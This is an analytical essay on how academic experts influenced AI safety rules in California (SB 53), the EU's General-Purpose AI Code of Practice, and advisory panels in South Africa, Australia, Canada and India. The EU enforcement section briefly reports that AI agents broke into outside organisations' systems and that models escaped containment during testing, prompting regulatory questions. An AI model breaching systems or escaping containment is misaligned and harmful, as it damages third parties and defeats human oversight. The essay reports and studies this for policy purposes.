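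| Thresholds that can change | Computing power and training cost, which a board could update | Training cost | Computing power, plus revenue for the stricter duties; only the legislature can change them |

The audit requirement had lasted about seven weeks. Developers no longer have to make detailed disclosures about outside testers, only state how far such testers were involved. The attorney general lost the power to update definitions, and the state's technology department will instead send the legislature recommendations each year. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the stricter duties rose to $500 million. Developers no longer have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, unless the theft causes death or injury.

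A few changes, however, made the rules stricter. A risk now counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in the July text. Developers below the revenue threshold must now publish basic facts about their models.

The whistleblower clause is harder to judge. The expert group only set out the advantages and drawbacks of wider coverage, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the group recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. Removing contractors therefore weakened the bill without clearly contradicting the group's report. The newspaper also describes the law as protecting people mostly after harm has happened. According to the committee, employees with safety duties can also report a specific and substantial danger in advance,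 but only if it stems from a catastrophic risk. That condition is hard to meet for an engineer who notices a worrying test result.

SB 53 omits other recommendations. It gives independent researchers no legal protection when they test a model without the company's permission. It does not require developers to explain where their training data came from, although a 2024 California law covers part of that subject. It also does not require them to provide figures on how people use their models.

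The committee's description of SB 53 changed along with the bill. In July its staff wrote that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the group. The September analysis still opens by saying that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", but later says, more accurately, that it incorporates "some" of them.

### Who shaped the final law

Newsom's preference for a lighter law explains much of this. He had vetoed one bill and could veto another, which gave his officials far more leverage than the experts had. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September hearing, records Wiener saying that he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode told the hearing that the negotiations had brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations.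 His claim is hard to accept for audits, because the committee's staff had just written that the deleted audit requirement matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

Companies also influenced the September amendments. The committee's staff said that Wiener had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. According to the San Francisco Public Press, his office acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the newspaper that companies feared whistleblowers would expose trade secrets, a concern consistent with the narrower protection in the final text. But the reporters could not establish who had asked for which change. Wiener's staff would not say, and the Senate did not release communications with his office. There is therefore good evidence that lobbying shaped the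 general direction of the amendments, but poor evidence that it shaped individual clauses.

Wiener's earlier work accounts for much of what remained. SB 1047 had already covered all five subjects in the table. By July 2025 he could also draw on Anthropic's proposal and a similar bill that New York's legislature had just passed. He might well have tried to restore some transparency duties even if Newsom had never convened the group. The safety plans in SB 53 are therefore weak evidence of academic influence.

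The timing is better evidence, because Wiener said in March that he was weighing the group's recommendations, and he expanded the bill soon after the final version of the group's report appeared. The borrowed details are the best evidence. The law kept the combined system of compulsory and voluntary incident reports, dropped most of the disclosures about outside testers, and replaced the power to revise thresholds with a duty to give advice. The group probably also strengthened the case for covering models that companies use internally. Large developers must now send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, by default every three months. Overall, the group probably changed the design of several duties and helped restore transparency to the bill. It did not persuade the state to verify what companies publish, although verification was half of the group's slogan.

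The report was also politically useful to almost everyone involved. Newsom could sign a frontier AI law without seeming to reverse his veto, because the law drew on advice he had requested. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom prominently credited the report in its 29 September announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In the same announcement, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said that the law "moves us towards" their principles, a fairly restrained endorsement. Anthropic told legislators in a letter of support that the bill was in keeping with the group's approach.

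Opponents of SB 53 also cited the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted its warning about company size to argue that the bill should not single out large developers. Their argument had some support in the report, which named the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. But the report also said that a revenue threshold may be appropriate when lawmakers want to spare start-ups, and Wiener gave sparing start-ups as his reason for singling out large developers.

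Academics outside the group provided further political cover. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office in the weeks before the signature, quotes support from Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Clark Barrett, who co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety. It also quotes Jessica Newman of Berkeley, who had reviewed the group's draft. The University of California backed the bill too, but it stood to benefit, because SB 53 directs the state to try to place CalCompute there. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have vetoed a second bill if the report hadn't existed. If he would have, the political cover mattered more than any clause the group inspired.

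### New York and Washington

Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to harmonise their rules so that developers would not face conflicting duties. In New York, companies used a similar argument to seek a weaker law. The state's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, when Wiener expanded SB 53. Like SB 53, the act required safety plans and incident reports, but it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones.

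According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53. So did Leading the Future, a political fund with money from OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with language that City & State New York described as "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53". The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted, and the Public Press reports that they preserved stronger provisions on accountability and liability in the version Hochul signed in December 2025.

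If New York had copied California's SB 53, that would have been poor evidence that the Californian experts' influence had spread. Companies promoted SB 53 in New York because it was milder than the bill it would have replaced, and they promoted the September version, which lacked the audits that matched the experts' advice. Anyone measuring the experts' influence by counting the states that adopted SB 53's wording would have counted New York as a success, even though the state would have ended up with a weaker law.

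Federal politicians have meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025, as SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, Congress was again discussing a moratorium on state AI rules, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). On 11 December President Donald Trump signed an executive order against what he called a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes. It directs the US attorney general to sue over state AI laws and threatens to withhold money for high-speed internet from states that do not comply. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Californian and New York laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal rule on catastrophic risk in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

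## How much power do academics have when they draft the rules?

While California's experts could only advise, academics in the European Union helped write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers of models such as GPT and Claude can meet their duties under the AI Act. They produced the starting text and much of the detail, but their power was limited. The European Commission chose the drafters and judged their work, companies commented on every draft, and the Act had already set the Code's scope.

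### What the Code does

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and help with the drafting of codes of practice. These codes are needed because the Act states its duties in general terms. Article 55, for example, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones, identified mainly by a compute threshold) to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify how much testing is enough or who should do it, and the Code fills such gaps.

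Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that officials will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, and that a company opting out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that chapter. However, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) noted that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

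The drafters could not adopt the Code themselves, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, had to judge whether it was adequate. The Commission could also approve it through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of an EU law. The European Parliament had no vote. The Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the Code was late or inadequate, so the drafters had little to gain by resisting the Commission.

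The Commission also did not let the academics decide which companies owed the duties they drafted. It wrote separate guidelines on which models count as general-purpose and when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties for it.

### The 13 drafters

The AI Office selected five chairs and eight vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including no financial interests), and gender and geographical balance. The table gives their main affiliations when they began.

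| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante), Alexander Peukert (Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), Céline Castets-Renard (Ottawa) |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford), Alexander Zacherl (independent) |
| Technical measures against risk | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center), Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge) |
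| Governance of risk | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Anka Reuel (Stanford), Markus Anderljung (GovAI) |

Nine of the 13 chairs came from universities, seven of them outside the EU. In autumn 2024, three members of the European Parliament questioned how the Commission had chosen the chairs and why it had given several of the posts to people from outside the EU.

The complaint about geography is weaker than the count of universities suggests, because Castets-Renard is French and Schaake is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. The Act also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps with codes, which is difficult without people who know them. The concern about procedure is stronger. An official body chose the people who would write a text that it would later assess, and voters had no direct say in either step. The Commission published general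 criteria, but an outsider cannot tell from them why one qualified applicant got a post and another did not.

### Three drafts in four months

Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Each could comment in the working groups or in writing. The AI Office had already collected nearly 430 replies to a consultation. The drafters published their first three texts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025. The final Code appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline.

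Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and sent 354 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The drafters then had three weeks to read them and produce a new text. They said they had mostly clarified and added detail. They also warned that suggestions they had accepted might not appear in the final Code, and that they might not have reached the passages they left unchanged. An unchanged clause in the second draft is therefore poor evidence that the drafters had rejected criticism of it.

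Governments had their own meetings with the chairs, who presented the first draft to national experts on 27 November, spoke to the AI Board on 10 December and met a working group of the European Parliament the next day. The chairs could have changed the text in response to any of these meetings.

The structure of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice became simpler during drafting. The first draft had 22 measures, and the third had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Because the drafters merged some subjects, individual clauses are a better guide to how strict each version was than the number of commitments.

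### The list of systemic risks

The first draft required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- automated AI research, which could speed up development unpredictably;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

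Most of this list was already in an explanatory passage of the Act, which mentions weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control, disinformation and discrimination. The passage also mentions models that train other models, but the drafters went further by making automated AI research a risk in its own right. That entry is the clearest sign of their own judgement, or of the AI safety research they drew on.

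The second draft kept the list of risks under a separate commitment called "Taxonomy". The third cut the compulsory risks to four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a list of risks that companies could consider, and automated AI research lost its separate entry. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the change made important protections voluntary. The final Code kept the four compulsory risks but also required companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

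Parliament and civil society groups probably deserve some credit for that last change, because it followed their protest and partly addressed it. But the Act itself defines systemic risk to include effects on fundamental rights, so the text would fit equally well if the Commission's lawyers had asked for the correction on their own.

The earlier cut is even harder to attribute. Companies gained from a shorter list and met regularly with the chairs. But many AI safety researchers also regard catastrophic misuse and loss of control as the most urgent risks of advanced models, and several of the drafters came from that field. These drafters may have wanted a narrower list without any pressure from companies. Only the removal of automated AI research counts against this explanation, because safety researchers take that subject seriously. The final Code treats it only as a capability that can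 contribute to other risks.

### Testing by outsiders

In the first draft, companies had to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. After release, they would enable further independent testing, for example by giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against legitimate work. The Californian expert group recommended similar protection a few months later.

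In the first published text, the drafters asked participants when outside assessment before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. They were therefore already considering exceptions to their own clause. Companies may have suggested these exceptions, because the first workshop for model providers took place on 23 October, three weeks before the text came out.

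The second draft changed the title "Independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments" to "External risk assessment", dropping the word "independent", though this did not necessarily change the duty itself. The third draft required independent external assessment before release unless a company could show that the model was sufficiently safe. The final Code still requires independent evaluators, with two main exceptions for models similar to others already shown to be safe enough and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

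The second exception closely addresses the drafters' own question about an immature industry. It also suits companies, which have some control over how hard they search. Because the drafters might have made this change anyway, it isn't clear evidence of the companies' influence. Even with its exceptions, the requirement survived, unlike California's audit clause.

Much now depends on who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The drafters asked this question in 2024, and the AI Office has been working on an answer. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators would need relevant expertise and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A strict standard would make the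 evaluations more credible but could let more companies say they had found nobody suitable.

### What the drafters left open

Officials gained influence over the Code after the academics had finished, as one of the less contested commitments shows. Under the first draft, companies were to assign responsibility for systemic risk to their executives and boards, for example through a risk committee. In the final text this became Commitment 8, which divides the work into oversight, ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires adequate resources and a "healthy risk culture".

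The four parts resemble the "three lines" model of corporate risk management, which separates the managers who take risks from the specialists who monitor them and the auditors who check both. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, recommended that model for AI companies in 2022, and another GovAI researcher, Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group responsible for this part of the Code. The timing and the resemblance make influence plausible but don't establish it, because banks and other firms have long used the model and any governance specialist could have suggested it.

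Companies then needed to know what the commitment meant in practice. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interpreted the clause based on its wording, legal context and purpose. The report says the division of responsibilities most needs clarifying, and provides a detailed checklist for it. A checklist published by the regulator may affect companies' behaviour as much as the original clause, and the 13 drafters have no formal control over it.

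### Did model providers get privileged access?

In each drafting round, the chairs and vice-chairs held workshops for companies that develop general-purpose models, in addition to the meetings open to all participants. In 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while civil society groups had far less chance to discuss the text with its drafters.

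The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justified the workshops by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code. The Commission promised to share minutes with all participants. In March 2025 the chairs announced plans for more workshops with civil society organisations and with businesses that build on other companies' models.

The justification is partly reasonable. Developers know which tests are feasible, and a voluntary code would achieve little if no major developer signed it. But the need for their signatures also gives companies leverage, since they could threaten to stay out. Other participants could see from the minutes what companies had asked for, but they did not get an equal chance to argue back. The extra workshops came in the last drafting round, by which time providers were due to hold their fourth workshop. The complaint about unequal access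 is therefore well founded, but the two examples above show how difficult it is to tell whether that access changed particular clauses.

### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission formally recognised the Code as a compliance tool (MLex, 2025). Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. The Commission's list later reached 28 and includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

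The total is little help in judging the safety chapter, which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Many signatories are small firms that will probably never develop such a model. It matters more that most of the leading American developers accepted commitments on outside evaluation and loss of control.

Meta refused to sign the 2025 Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The leading Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. However, Meta did sign a separate 2026 European code on marking AI-generated content, according to the Commission. That code makes no demands about catastrophic risk, so Meta seems to have objected to the content of the 2025 Code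 and not just its form.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers against model providers for the first year, until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. Earlier that year, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

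The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the requests showed the Office now expected companies to have prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

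During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, and the Commission began questioning both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Article 55 suggests that it does, since it refers to risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The code's drafters could not have closed this gap, because a code cannot extend the law it is based on.

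By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, summarised an open letter urging the Commission to follow its questions, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. The signatories included three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

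That criticism applies to the Code as well as to the Office. A company can write a thorough safety framework and describe its tests in detail, but its commitments will have little effect if nobody can verify the description. The drafters could require documents and outside evaluators, but they had no power to give the AI Office more staff.

### The scientific panel

Academics also advise on enforcement through a permanent body, the scientific panel of independent experts provided for in Article 68 of the Act. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, 16 months after the first parts of the Act began to apply. Most work in academia, according to the Commission, which allowed no more than three nationals of any one country. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and their declarations of interest are public. They may not work for a model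 provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

University centres are well represented on the panel. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belongs to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, two other current members of the centre and two former members also sit on the panel. So do Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald, who are four of the Code's 13 drafters. Their knowledge of the text should help the Office to apply it, but they may also have to advise on the weaknesses of their own work.

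The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category although nobody has placed it there. An alert lets academics raise a problem that officials have overlooked and makes it more awkward for officials to ignore, but the Commission decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model or place it in that category.

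The panel's known contribution so far has been less formal. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. The meeting therefore returned to automated AI research, which had lost its separate place in the Code. Some of the panel's members had originally given it that place.

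After that meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, and does not mention a qualified alert in its account. At their next meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first projects, whose topics include evaluations, cyber risks and loss of control.

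## Why does academic advice often stop short of law?

The academics who drafted the EU's Code were adding detail to an existing statute. Academics in South Africa, Australia, Canada and India have advised governments that had no such law, and their advice did not lead directly to one in any of these countries. In South Africa, the most recent case, the government turned to academics only after its own officials had made an embarrassing mistake.

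### A policy with invented sources

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, after the Cabinet approved it for public comment. The draft proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission and a National AI Safety Institute. The implementation plan in the Government Gazette's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) scheduled regulatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and draft requirements for less risky uses, for 2026/27.

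Two weeks later, News24 reported that the draft cited academic journals that did not exist. At least six of the 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it had damaged the policy's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

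The department suspended two officials, who acknowledged that they had used ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. Its director-general linked the references to a Chilean document officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the invented references came from it. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, MPs asked whether the department had the expertise to lead AI policy. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi replied, as Moonstone reported.

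Malatsi had by then appointed a panel to review the policy. Its chair, Benjamin Rosman, directs the Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), which studies AI in general and includes ethicists and lawyers. Two of the other six members also hold university posts. Vukosi Marivate is at the University of Pretoria, and Alison Gillwald, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, is at the University of Cape Town, which also hosts an African AI safety hub. The other four are two lawyers, a member of the National Planning Commission and a cybersecurity specialist from the CSIR, a state research council. Malatsi contacted all seven himself, according to MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026).

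Some MPs questioned how Malatsi had chosen the members and why he wanted a small panel instead of a larger meeting with many interested groups. He answered that the panel was manageable and balanced, and that the department would still consult others, ITWeb reported. The members work unpaid and had to declare conflicts of interest.

### Advice without drafting power

The panel does not write the policy. It advises the minister, and officials then redraft the text. Mzekandaba (2026) listed its five tasks in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*:

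- assess the positions and evidence in the withdrawn draft;
- identify sections that the department should revise, expand or remove, and give reasons;
- recommend verified sources to replace the fictitious ones;
- give written opinions on questions from the minister;
- review the new draft and state whether it accurately reflects the panel's recommendations and whether serious concerns remain.

The final review gives the panel more leverage than most advisers have. Malatsi would find it awkward to send the Cabinet a text that his own experts had said did not reflect their advice, especially after the first withdrawal. But the panel has that leverage only if people outside the department learn what it concluded, and none of its five tasks includes publishing anything.

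The department also limits the panel's work from the start. It gives members a document setting out the government's priorities and policy direction, and asks them to assess the old draft against it. This makes it easier for the experts to object to individual positions than to the general direction.

Rosman told MyBroadband that, under the terms of reference, officials "are not obligated to do everything we say", and that the panel did not know all the political constraints. In Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*, he says he aims to protect people from harm, allow innovation and build the country's ability to develop AI itself. Many different policies could fit these aims, so finding them in the redraft would be weak evidence of his influence.

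### What the panel has changed so far

The department originally gave the panel July and August to advise and planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By September 2026, Malatsi was promising only to put the draft before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year, in March 2027 (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). Public comment will come after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*), and the department will not release the text until the Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

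In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Without the redraft or a briefing, neither MPs nor the public can tell which of the panel's recommendations the department has accepted.

The panel may have strengthened the case for letting each sector write its own AI strategy, but the department had been considering this approach before the panel existed. In July, van Rooyen (2026) wrote in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that the government would provide guidelines and leave the strategies to individual sectors. An official had already told an audience in October 2025, "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy", and described a menu of options for each sector (Daily Maverick, 2025). The withdrawn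 draft also planned strategies for individual sectors.

The seven proposed institutions will be a better test of the panel's influence. If the redraft omits them and it turns out that the panel opposed them in its written advice, the panel can reasonably claim to have influenced the change. That claim will be weaker if finance officials also opposed the institutions because of their cost.

The policy will probably also leave out things that worry the panel's chair. Rosman expects AI to cost South Africa "ridiculous numbers of jobs" but says the policy can't yet fully address the problem, as van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*. He was still chairing the panel in early December, when he discussed the redraft in TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026).

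Even if the department accepts all the panel's recommendations, the result will be a statement of the government's intentions. New legal duties for developers would require an act of Parliament or regulations under an existing one. In November the parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, so MPs may eventually go further than the department has asked its experts to.

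### Australia, Canada and India

The other three governments also had prominent academics to advise them, but they stopped at different stages.

| Country | Who chose the advisers | What the advisers supported | What the government did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The industry minister | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Proposed them in 2024 and left them out of its 2025 plan | Existing laws and regulators could deal with most risks |
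| Canada | Successive innovation ministers chose the advisory council; other researchers campaigned on their own | Passing the government's bill, with changes | Let the bill lapse and did not revive it after the 2025 election | Too much emphasis on warnings and regulation |
| India | The electronics and IT ministry | Guidelines, with no separate AI law for now | Published the guidelines | Existing laws covered the known risks, and innovation came first |

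Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, appointed a temporary group of 12 AI experts in February 2024. They included Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and Jeannie Paterson, who co-directed the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics. In September his department published a paper proposing ten guardrails for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Companies would have had to test their systems, keep records, allow human control and tell people when AI was making decisions about them. They would also have needed conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. The department presented the guardrails as its own, so readers cannot tell which came from the group.

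Labor won the May 2025 election, but Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, made productivity a central theme of the new term. In August the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on the economy, estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to economic activity over a decade. It recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had shown where existing laws fell short. Husic, by then a backbencher, called for an AI act. The National AI Plan of December 2025 adopted the commission's position, though it also confirmed funding for a government AI safety institute.

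The expert group was at a disadvantage against the commission because it was temporary and owed its access to a minister who had left. The commission is permanent, and its arguments addressed the treasurer's main concern.

Canadian officials wrote an AI bill before most researchers took a public position on it. François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for companies. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In April 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who had co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI, and dozens of other researchers and business people signed an open letter urging Parliament to pass the bill. Bengio later told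 a parliamentary committee that the matter was urgent.

Other academics thought AIDA was badly designed. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised it for leaving too much to regulations and giving too little independence to the proposed AI commissioner, who would have worked within the ministry that promotes the industry. Several scholars and civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and start again. In late 2023, Champagne responded to criticism by proposing a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose systems.

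The committee was still working on the privacy part of Bill C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025. The governor general ended the parliamentary session at his request, and the bill lapsed. The Liberals won the April election under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced AIDA. Instead, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He also noted that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints.

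India differs because its advisers did not ask for a law. In 2025 the electronics and IT ministry set up a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Its members included officials, a technology lawyer and a Microsoft researcher. Unlike the South African panel, the committee drafted guidelines itself, and the ministry published them on 5 November 2025. The guidelines set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and recommended a governance group drawn from several parts of government, supported by a committee of experts. The drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and other subjects covered many of the risks.

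Ravindran's committee is unlikely to have persuaded ministers against an AI statute. The same ministry had already told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. In March 2024 it told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models, but it dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups and investors protested. The ministry chose the committee's members, and given this history it could have expected them to advise against a statute.

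Although India decided not to pass an AI law, it has used existing law to impose some binding rules on AI. Two weeks before it published the guidelines, the ministry proposed requiring online platforms to label AI-generated content, and it adopted a version of the requirement in February 2026.

### Why the advice stopped

The cases give little support to the most obvious explanation, that academics lack drafting power. Ravindran's committee wrote its own text, but no statute resulted. The Californian experts could only advise, yet details of their report entered a law. Drafting power affects the content of a rule once a government has decided to make one, but matters much less before that.

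A change in government priorities better explains why academic advice often stops short of law. None of the three governments lost power to another party during these events, but in Australia and Canada a new minister took over and put economic growth ahead of new safety rules. A new minister doesn't have to listen to advisers a predecessor chose. South Africa's panel has the same weakness, because Malatsi chose its members himself and a successor could ignore or replace them.

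Lost parliamentary time mattered most in Canada. AIDA had been before Parliament for two and a half years, partly because the government had tied it to a contested privacy reform. A separate AI bill might have moved faster, though critics would still have thought it too vague. Lost time cannot be the whole explanation, since the Liberals could have tried again after the election and didn't.

Disagreement among academics probably made AIDA easier to abandon. Haas and Cross both expect experts to have more influence when they agree. Canadian politicians could find respected researchers who wanted the bill passed at once and others who wanted it withdrawn, so Solomon did not have to reject academic opinion as a whole.

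All three governments openly gave economic reasons for holding back, but there is less evidence that diplomatic pressure influenced them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned other governments against tightening rules on American technology companies. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. These threats gave Canada and Australia a reason to be cautious, but neither government said they were the reason for its decision, and both had domestic economic arguments for making the same choice. Solomon's remark about the United States and China comes closest to admitting such pressure, but he may have meant only that Canadian rules would achieve little alone.

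Comparing only governments that passed no law cannot show which of these causes was decisive. California also had technology companies that opposed strict rules and a governor worried about growth, but it still passed a statute. The important difference was probably that Newsom and Wiener both wanted one.

### Does unused advice still matter?

Advisers can argue that passing a law is too narrow a measure of success. Governments may use the advice later or in a weaker form, and it may help them avoid mistakes.

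Australia offers some support for this. On the day it proposed the mandatory guardrails, the government issued a voluntary safety standard with ten guardrails. Nine were almost the same as the mandatory ones, but the tenth replaced conformity assessment with a commitment to consult the people a system affects. In October 2025 the government condensed the standard into guidance with six practices. Much of the substance survived as soft law, but without the requirement that companies prove their compliance. A future government that wants a statute can start from this text, although it could also have taken similar duties from the EU's AI Act and international standards.

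Canada also kept some measures that did not depend on AIDA. The government introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023 and opened a state AI safety institute in November 2024. Both came while ministers still expected AIDA to pass. The code was meant to fill the gap until then, but the bill lapsed, leaving no law to replace the code.

Preventing a bad rule is a form of influence, but people disagree about which rules are bad. Scassa and other critics could see the end of AIDA as a chance to write a better law, but for Bengio and his fellow signatories it meant a delay they had called dangerous. The critics would have the stronger case if Canada had passed an improved bill soon afterwards. Their criticism helped produce Champagne's amendments, but those lapsed too.

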